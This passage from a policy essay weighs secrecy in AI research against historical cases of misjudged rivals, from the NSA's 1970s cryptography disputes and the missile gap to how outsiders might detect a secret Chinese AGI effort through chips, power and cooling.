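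The exemption also covers the results of research, not every tool used to produce them. Under restrictions like those of June 2026, a foreign student would not gain access to a frontier model by planning to publish.

### The dispute over codes in the 1970s

The government has tried to hold back an academic field before, in the case of cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. Intelligence agencies did most of the work in the field until university researchers made several major advances in the 1970s. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, warned an engineering society, the IEEE, that papers at its upcoming symposium might break arms export law. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*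 (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

In October 1977, a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, who taught there. Six months later, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order forbidding Davida to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The order gave no reason or end date and did not mention a way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. According to an NSA history quoted in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021), Inman had chosen to "err on the side of national security" with the scrambler.

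After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order in October. The formal remedies seem to have played little part, and an inventor without a university administration or a senator to help might have waited much longer. In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, Bremer (1978) says that the foundation did not use the formal remedies and credits action by the university's administration. A senator requested a hearing for the Seattle inventors. Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that the NSA never held one, then announced that the danger was less severe than it had first thought.

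The NSA also tried to influence research grants. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation (NSF) that publishing the likely results of proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest would seriously harm national security, and suggested that they seek NSA funding instead. NSF funded both proposals, but Adleman's grant required him to hold back potentially sensitive results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version.

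The eventual compromise was voluntary. Researchers could send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and could ignore the agency's advice. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it resolved with the authors. Davida opposed even this arrangement because it might become compulsory. The NSA, by contrast, worried that a single "blockbuster" paper could slip through and do serious damage.

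Wallerstein doubts that the arrangement would suit other sciences. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and the agency reviewing them understood the subject. A single AI conference now draws hundreds of times as many authors as cryptography had researchers. Officials could perhaps review a narrow category of AI papers, such as those on attacking codes in current use, but not the whole field.

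### The NSA's request in 2026

Almost 50 years later, the NSA again had reason to worry about code-breaking research, this time inside AI companies. At first the companies published their findings. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and an improved attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed the timing. The internet is moving to new standards that should withstand quantum computers, so attacks found now can expose a weak candidate before it is widely adopted.

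The later discoveries affected codes already in use. On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. It was unclear whether every company had paused. On December 8, the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

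In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new standards. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned. The statement does not confirm the NSA's request or announce a pause.

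Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, had argued against a pause the day before in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports careful disclosure, because defenders may need time to repair a system before attackers learn of the flaw. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because people come to trust codes that survive attempts to break them, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

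The argument is persuasive about research but does not fully account for theft. A rival might eventually make the same discovery, but stealing it would be faster. Confining the work to a small, well-protected team would reduce this risk while still letting defenders learn which systems to replace. A complete pause would protect undiscovered secrets from theft, but defenders would not learn about them.

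Secrecy also made it harder for the public to judge the danger. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, explains that neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards. People confused the secret findings with separate research that Anthropic had just published, and rumours spread that attackers would soon be able to break into banks. The companies' new safeguards could do more lasting harm by blocking legitimate research, because a university cryptographer testing a code uses the same techniques as someone attacking it.

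The NSA's reported request does not match any of the legal tools in the table. There was no patent application for a secrecy order to cover, and the research was private. But the companies had good reason to cooperate after Anthropic received the export control letter in June. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". Davida had an official order to protest against, but when a company agrees to a private request, the public and the courts have nothing to review.

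### Why the law fits distillation poorly

A rival can also learn from a stronger model without stealing its weights or reading a secret paper, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

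Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it to make small, cheap models out of their own large ones. The dispute is about permission, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

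Existing intellectual property law gives American companies little help:

- **Copyright:** American copyright protects work by human authors, so many of a model's answers have no copyright owner. The distilled model also need not repeat any answer word for word.
- **Patents:** A patent covers a particular method, which the distiller may not use. American patents also do not generally apply to training that takes place in China.
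- **Trade secrets:** The weights are secret, but the company sells the answers to the public, and the law allows people to study a product they obtained honestly. A company has a better claim if the distiller used false identities.
- **Contract:** Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract, but a supplier may not be able to identify who was behind an account, let alone collect damages in China.

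Congress could ban unauthorised distillation, but a broad ban would stop much of the academic research that trains small models on the answers of larger ones. It would also be hard to reconcile with American developers' defence of their own use of other people's books and articles as training data. Companies can act sooner by closing suspicious accounts and limiting how many questions a customer may ask. These measures need exceptions for outside safety testers, whose thousands of automated questions can look like distillation.

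### Security levels for model weights

The weights are easier to protect, at least until a company offers the model to the public. RAND researchers proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the attacker a developer wants to stop. The table's last column is a judgement about how each level would affect outside researchers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Likely effect on outside research |
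|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Almost none |
| SL2 | Professionals making a limited effort | Little |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal insiders | Outsiders can query a model but seldom hold its weights |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Close study requires supervised access |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those same states | Close study takes place only inside an isolated site |

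An attacker at the top level might have more than 1,000 people, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Some could try to break in over the network while others recruited employees, tampered with chips before delivery, or inferred details of a model from a building's power use. Defending against all this would probably require guarded data centres with no connection to outside networks, bans on personal devices, and a rule that two people must approve any sensitive action. The NSA adopted that rule after its contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified documents in 2013.

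Such conditions could drive researchers away. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, said that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, thinks the burden would be much smaller, because most employees do not need to read the full weights and only the small groups working directly with them would face the strictest rules. Universities could benefit from the same design if a developer let them send experiments into the secure site and receive the results, though checking them for leaks would take time.

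Even SL5 would not make a public model safe from copying. Nevo says there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. Researchers have recovered part of an OpenAI model by querying it. Distillation would still work, because it needs only the model's answers. A government that wanted complete secrecy would have to keep its best model away from the public, and so give up most of the economic benefit and much of the outside testing.

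### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Protecting a model's weights gives the most security for the least harm to research. A single theft of the weights gives away the whole model, while most outside researchers can do useful work without them. The main exception is research on a model's internal calculations, which needs some form of supervised access.

Keeping methods secret is harder to justify, because the benefit ends when a rival finds the same method or hires someone who knows it. Two American companies separately found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography within a few months, so such a result may not stay secret for long. If a Chinese laboratory would discover a training method on its own four months later, hiding it gains four months at most. During that time, outsiders can't repeat the experiments or point out mistakes. Secrecy can also lead each country to overestimate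 the other's progress.

The case for secrecy is weakest for safety findings. A rival that learns how to detect a deceptive model is less likely to cause a disaster that would harm both countries, so the country that publishes the method benefits too. Some findings, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, also serve as instructions for an attack. It is reasonable to delay publishing those briefly while developers fix the problem.

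Secrecy would hurt universities more than companies, because companies can still read their own unpublished work. Academics cannot afford to train frontier models, so they depend on published methods and on open-weight models, many of which now come from China. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private too. If both the United States and China closed their research, independent scientists would have to study safety on models much less capable than the ones that worried their governments.

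Time limits would reduce these losses. Under Adleman's grant, officials had 60 days to decide whether to classify a result, and if they did nothing, he could publish it. A similar deadline for the few AI findings that could cause immediate harm would give defenders time to prepare. It would also require the government to explain any longer delay, which neither Davida's secrecy order nor the NSA's reported request did.

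## Past errors: imagined races and missed weapons programmes

Secrecy has misled governments about their rivals before. Between the 1940s and the 1990s, the United States and its allies raced against a German atomic bomb programme and Soviet bomber and missile fleets that were far smaller than they believed. They were also late to recognise the Soviet atomic bomb, Soviet biological weapons and Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear weapon.

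Haydn Belfield, a British researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in 2022 that AI experts could also end up racing an imagined rival. His main examples are the Manhattan Project and the American missile build-up of the late 1950s. In both, brilliant and well-meaning people believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy, called for a crash programme, and later learned that the enemy had no such programme. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), a version of the argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, adds that some crash programmes are justified, and that the atomic scientists were right to begin theirs given what they knew in 1942. The argument is mostly sound, but historians and declassified documents correct it in several places.

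### The feared German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the following summer the German army had a section for nuclear physics. Many of the scientists who urged Britain and the United States to build a bomb were Jewish refugees who knew how good the German physicists were. American fears peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). That June, Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. Compton had no access to intelligence about German work and assumed that German scientists had reached the same conclusions he had. His warning also supported his request for a faster American programme.

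The German scientists knew a bomb was possible but thought it would be harder to build than the Americans did. The historian Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) describes a review in the winter of 1941–42 that found Germany could not make atomic bombs in time to affect the war. The army then handed the research to a civilian council. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg expressed doubts about a bomb to the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and a military delegation, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*.

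The Bulletin article reduces all this to a single decision by Hitler. According to the historians, army officials and Speer made the choice over about six months, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that Speer was reluctant even to raise the subject with Hitler. Research also continued, with Speer's support. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, insists that this research was a real nuclear weapons programme. But the programme employed fewer than 100 people, cost about a thousandth as much as the Manhattan Project, and never produced a self-sustaining chain reaction.

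The United States committed to building a bomb at almost the same time that Germany decided against it, and eventually spent about $2 billion. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was not leading to a bomb. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and saw no sign of the industrial plants that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this conclusion as final until someone had explained away every report to the contrary, a standard that could hardly have been met without occupying Germany.

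Samuel Goudsmit was the scientific leader of a mission that followed Allied troops into German laboratories. In November 1944 he concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the following spring. The project did not slow down, and its target became Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. The decision to start the project is therefore easier to defend than the failure to reconsider it.

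Belfield suggests that fear of Germany led to nuclear weapons being developed perhaps a decade earlier than they otherwise would have been, partly because the Soviet Union could later steal what the Americans had learned. This claim is speculative, since a government at war had reason to want such a weapon whatever Germany was doing.

### Why Rotblat left and his colleagues stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British delegation at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to leave the project once the German threat had faded. His doubts began in March 1944, when he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat also reasoned that because the work was taking the Americans so long, the Germans were unlikely to finish first. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he explained that he stayed because he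 couldn't rule out a German shortcut. When he learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. In his view, even these scientists were a minority, and most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. This is one man's memory after forty years, but it helps explain why the news about Germany changed so little, since by 1944 most of the staff had reasons to finish the bomb that did not depend on Germany building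 one.

They also never heard Rotblat's reasons for leaving. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to give atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. He easily disproved the main claims, and the head of intelligence at Los Alamos admitted that the file was worthless. He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was going. The official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland.

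### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In 1955 ten Bison bombers, probably all the Soviet Union had built, flew past a reviewing stand in Moscow. The Bison was a new type that appeared able to reach the United States. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft apparently came round again in different formations, so observers thought there were at least 20. Since some of any air force's planes are always under repair, analysts inferred that the Soviet Union might have 40.

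The United States responded by speeding up production of its own long-range bomber, the B-52. Supporters of air power had been asking for more bombers since at least 1948, as Arms Control Wonk (2012) points out, and most of the American fleet consisted of medium-range aircraft that the Air Force was already buying. The scare therefore enlarged a build-up that had already begun. In July 1956, U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, although the Air Force had claimed that nearly 100 existed. The flights led to a correction, and by 1958 the official estimate was close to the truth.

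The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the CIA's estimates at the time, describes the American reaction as "somewhat panicked". His *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* shows that analysts had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After Sputnik, they moved the date to 1958 or 1959 and forecast hundreds of missiles. His figures also show large underestimates of shorter-range Soviet weapons.

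| Soviet weapons | American forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700–800, forecast in 1955–57 | Never more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers |
| Refuelling tankers | 850 by 1959, forecast in 1954 | About 70 |
| ICBM launchers | Up to 500 by mid-1961, forecast in December 1957 | 4 in 1961 |
| Medium bombers | About 700 by 1958, forecast in 1954–57 | More than twice as many by 1960 |
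| Launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles | 250 by mid-1961, then no growth, forecast in 1960 | 709 by mid-1964 |

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959, Air Force intelligence thought that the missile worked and the Soviet Union was already deploying it. Analysts at the CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly thought that the missile had problems. The CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) credits estimates from late 1959 with a more realistic date for the first deployment, but those estimates also began the open dispute with the Air Force over how many missiles would follow.

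Belfield, following the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner who had believed in the missile gap, says that a secret estimate in 1961 found exactly four Soviet ICBMs. The documents show that four is the right number, but that analysts took longer to establish it. In June 1961 they still could not confirm any launch site beyond the test range, though they had fairly good evidence of at least two to four groups of sites (CIA (1961)). In September, new information led them to cut the estimate sharply to 10–25 launchers, according to the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). A 1963 estimate put the number of launchers for the first-generation missile at four, all in one place, as a document from the US State Department shows. The United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961.

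Belfield thinks the scare brought American ICBMs forward by about five years. That is probably an overestimate, because President Eisenhower had already made them a top national priority in 1955. The scare did lead the country to buy more missiles, and it kept buying them after the gap had disappeared. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles alone. That year Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, explained that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, and that the United States had to guard against that possibility because it did not know Soviet intentions (Weapons and Warfare).

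The Soviet Union reached 1,450 ICBMs in 1971, five years later than the Air Force had forecast. Nobody can say how many it would have built if the United States had built fewer.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. A year earlier, in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the CIA had told President Truman that the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. The agency's first estimate, in 1946, had been better, with a range of 1950 to 1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that the forecasts became "more precise but less accurate" as the analysts did more work.

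The analysts' main mistake was to conclude that a uranium shortage would hold back the Soviet programme. They expected a shortage because the United States and Britain controlled nearly all the world's high-grade ore, export restrictions covered the equipment for processing it, and pre-war geological surveys had shown little usable uranium in the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union was using ore that was sometimes only 1–2% uranium, and by 1946 it was mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about.

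Good evidence against the estimate arrived within months. In late 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his factory was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. The factory was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3–5 tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal a month. Shipping papers supplied by a source showed that some of the calcium went to a Soviet uranium plant. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, but they relied on the estimate to reject that reading, on the grounds that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium.

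They also assumed that the Soviet Union could move no faster than the Manhattan Project had. But Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work, could read an official American history of how to make one, and had help from German specialists and from spies such as Klaus Fuchs. As late as 1950, the CIA did not believe that espionage had helped the Soviet programme. Steury adds that German expertise should have alarmed the analysts more, since Heisenberg had been "on the verge of building a bomb" in 1945. That overstates what the Germans had achieved, and suggests how long the wartime fear of a German bomb has lasted.

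The United States discovered the Soviet test because it was looking for fallout. On September 3, an American plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters, the first real detection after 111 false alarms. Burr (2009) reports that on September 20, three days before Truman announced the test, a CIA paper still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb.

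Missing one Soviet programme made the government more willing to believe in larger ones. The surprise contributed to NSC 68, a policy paper from April 1950 that called for a huge increase in military spending. The paper relied on a forecast of 200 Soviet atomic bombs by mid-1954, which turned out to be too high.

### Soviet biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and stockpiling of such weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and Soviet leaders secretly expanded their programme. Within two years they had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that ostensibly developed vaccines and medicines. It did some of that work, but its laboratories and factories also worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox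 weapons. At its height the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

Western governments had suspicions but little proof. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found the explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Researchers later visited the city and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

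Defectors revealed how large the programme was. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat began. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. They provided information that satellites could not, because a factory that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines.

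This missed programme also involved an imagined race, because many Soviet officials assumed that the American renunciation was a trick and that a secret programme continued. Alibek said he believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no such programme. The belief was probably not the only reason for the Soviet effort. Once Biopreparat existed, thousands of careers depended on it, and its managers had little incentive to find out that the United States had stopped.

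### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre near Baghdad that the inspectors were already visiting. One method used large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. Western analysts did not expect a country to revive this technique, because the United States had dropped it as inefficient after using it in the Manhattan Project.

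When the American-led air campaign began in January 1991, the target list included two nuclear sites. After Iraq's defeat, United Nations inspectors with much wider powers found more than 20. In June, guided by a defector's information, they photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Estimates of how much longer Iraq would have needed to build a bomb range from about a year to several.

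The discovery may have contributed to a later mistake in the other direction. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because it had bought aluminium tubes that could be used for enrichment. After the invasion of 2003, investigators found that Iraq had not been rebuilding the programme. Its record of deception had made innocent purchases look suspicious.

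### Why the estimates went wrong

American estimates of Soviet forces often leaned towards the worst plausible case. Garthoff explains that analysts thought an underestimate could end in defeat, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. But the extra American weapons also gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more, and analysts almost never allowed for that. They also kept predicting a moment of greatest danger. From 1946 to 1952 it was usually 18 months to two years away, however much time had passed. In December 1960, Air Force intelligence warned of a "very critical twenty-four month period" in which Soviet leaders might exploit their advantage. The Cuban missile crisis did come within two years, but it arose from Soviet weakness in long-range missiles.

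A worst-case estimate can also be wrong if its assumptions are wrong. The 1947 report that dismissed the Bitterfeld calcium gave January 1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb "in the worst case". The bomb came four months earlier. Even the worst-case date was too late because it was based on the assumption that the Soviet Union would repeat the American schedule.

Analysts made the same mistake about what a rival wanted. The United States cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean, so its analysts expected the Soviet Union to build a great many of them and forecast too few of the shorter-range weapons in the table. Soviet planners worried more about American and allied forces in Europe, close to their own border. Compton's fear in 1942 and the Soviet belief in secret American germ weapons also came from assuming that a rival with the same knowledge would make the same choice.

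Institutional interests biased some estimates. The Air Force, which would receive most of the new American bombers and missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The lower estimates proved closer to the truth, but they also served the interests of the services that made them. Interest explains less of the error about the Soviet atomic bomb, since no part of the American government gained by expecting it late. Neglect was a larger cause. Steury found that the CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 and devoted none of them to the Soviet bomb.

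Secrecy made the errors harder to challenge. According to the Bulletin article, officials sidelined the Army and Navy's doubts about the missile gap. Garthoff's account suggests that readers of the secret estimates could see the disagreement. The public mostly could not see it, and Eisenhower had trouble answering his critics without revealing the U-2 flights.

Efforts to detect the missed biological and nuclear programmes shared a different weakness. Inspectors use a government's declarations to decide where to look, so a government that lies in them can steer inspectors away from what it is hiding. If outsiders still notice a suspicious site or piece of equipment that also has civilian uses, the government can claim it is for those. The Bitterfeld calcium was such good evidence because the programme needed large amounts of it and it had no plausible civilian use.

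### How far the comparison with AGI holds

These cases do not show how often governments misjudge their rivals, because they are famous for being errors. Three imagined races and three missed programmes do not mean that the two mistakes are equally common, or that most feared programmes are imaginary. To estimate a rate, a historian would need a list of all the programmes that governments suspected or should have suspected, including those they judged correctly. Garthoff's material also includes some correct judgements, such as the American forecast in March 1963 that the Soviet Union would have 700–750 launchers for its shorter-range missiles. It ended up with 709.

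The German case is the closest to the present one. Germany had able physicists and a uranium programme, but the Allies were wrong about its scale and urgency. China has strong AI companies whose models anyone can test, so the competition is real, but it may be a mistake to infer a state-led sprint from it. The Bulletin article's reassurance about an "AI gap", however, is out of date. It relied on American and allied dominance in research and talent in 2022, but by 2025 more of the leading AI researchers worked in China than in the United States.

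The article also cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that AI advances are easy to fake and that faking them could draw other countries into a costly effort to copy them. The ten Bisons had that effect. A company would struggle to fake the abilities of a model it has released, but a government could exaggerate what it has in secret, as Khrushchev did.

The uranium estimate shows the risk of judging China's progress mainly by its shortage of chips. The shortage is real, as the uranium shortage was, but analysts who are confident about one bottleneck may explain away signs that a rival has found a way around it, such as smuggled or rented chips or methods that need less compute. Chips are also much harder to interpret than the calcium was, because most of them have ordinary commercial uses.

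Time may be the largest difference between these cases and a race to AGI. The Allies needed nearly three years to establish that Germany had given up on a bomb, belief in the missile gap lasted almost four, and Biopreparat stayed largely hidden for about 15. Many advocates of an AGI sprint think a lead of a few months could be decisive. If they are right, a government will probably have to act on its first estimate before anyone can correct it. If progress is slower, better information could arrive while there is still time to stop, though only one scientist left Los Alamos because of the news that Germany had given up.

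## How a secret authoritarian sprint could go unnoticed

A democratic government would find it hard to keep an AGI sprint secret for long, because information leaks through courts, newspapers, financial markets and staff. A Chinese analyst could use public sources to follow the 2026 lawsuit over the secret rules for releasing AI models, Anthropic's warnings to investors and the fears that AI company employees described to Axios.

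An authoritarian government can close most of these channels. It can direct a company's work without asking a legislature for money or defending the order in an independent court. It can also punish researchers who talk, or limit researchers' travel, as China has reportedly begun to do. Seeing no sign of a sprint is therefore weaker evidence against one in China than in the United States.

Authoritarian states can hide a large project more easily than democracies can, but the difference is one of degree. The American public did not learn of the Manhattan Project until the bomb fell on Hiroshima, although Soviet spies knew much earlier. China's AI industry is also far more open than a Soviet weapons ministry was. Its companies publish papers, release model weights and report to shareholders. A secret sprint would have to draw its chips and staff from this industry, and outsiders might notice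 that they were missing.

### Chips and their owners

A sprint needs many chips, and only a few companies make the best ones, so a watching government would probably start by tracking chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares methods of finding AI hardware and uses Epoch AI's public databases to show how much outsiders already know. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the buildings that house only about 3 million, or 15%.

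Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million chips to China without naming a company. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder and leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and far more than a large training run needs.

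The 15% figure understates what outsiders can detect, because Epoch looked only for large sites and used only public sources. An intelligence agency could find more. But the 78% of chips with a known owner can also be falsely reassuring, since a sales record shows who bought a chip, not how it is being used now. If the Chinese government let a secret project use a tenth of the 1.1 million chips, or about 110,000, the worldwide count would not change.

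*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) still describes tracking chips as more reliable than searching for secret data centres. One reason is that developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites, so a few modest buildings could together replace a very large one. Another is that the supply chain is narrow. Three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, one Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the advanced processors.

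China is building its own AI chip supply chain, which foreign governments can't inspect. Huawei expects to produce 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026 and its competitor Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000, according to Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), testimony to Congress by a Brookings Institution researcher. These chips add much less compute than the same number of Nvidia chips would, but they never appear in American export records, so outsiders have to estimate the supply from what the factories can make. Chinese chipmakers want to raise their output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs that they cut into chips, from 20,000 to 100,000 a year within one or two years. An analyst who doesn't know whether they have succeeded could be wrong about new domestic compute by a factor of five, and uncertainty about how many chips on each wafer work could make the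 error larger.

### Buildings, cooling and electricity

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment is often easier to recognise than the building. About 10,000 H100-equivalents draw 10 megawatts and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but a site that draws this much power usually has rows of tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out in a satellite photograph.

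Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and smaller data centres use the same equipment as other businesses.

| Size of site, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an outside observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A large cooling plant and heavy power lines, which are difficult to hide |
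| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from one small public study, in which Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish a limit, and intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be hard to conceal.

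A sprint that copied current American methods would be far above this limit. The largest American data centres are approaching a gigawatt, which is 100 times the power at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre. American analysts would very probably see a Chinese site of that size, but they might not know what it was for. From above, a data centre that trains a secret model looks like one that serves a shopping website, and the owner could switch between the two uses without changing the exterior.

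Electricity records can help to identify a data centre, because it draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, a count that probably misses some in China. A government also has no access to a rival's utility bills, and national statistics are too coarse to reveal a single site. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, so a new one-gigawatt AI site would account for less than 0.2% of that year's growth.

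### Money and missing researchers

If China spent the same share of its GDP on a sprint as the United States spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak, it would spend about $80 billion a year. Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI developers, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. A sprint on the Manhattan Project's scale would therefore need much more money than any single Chinese developer has announced, and it might leave some trace in construction contracts, bank lending or suppliers' accounts.

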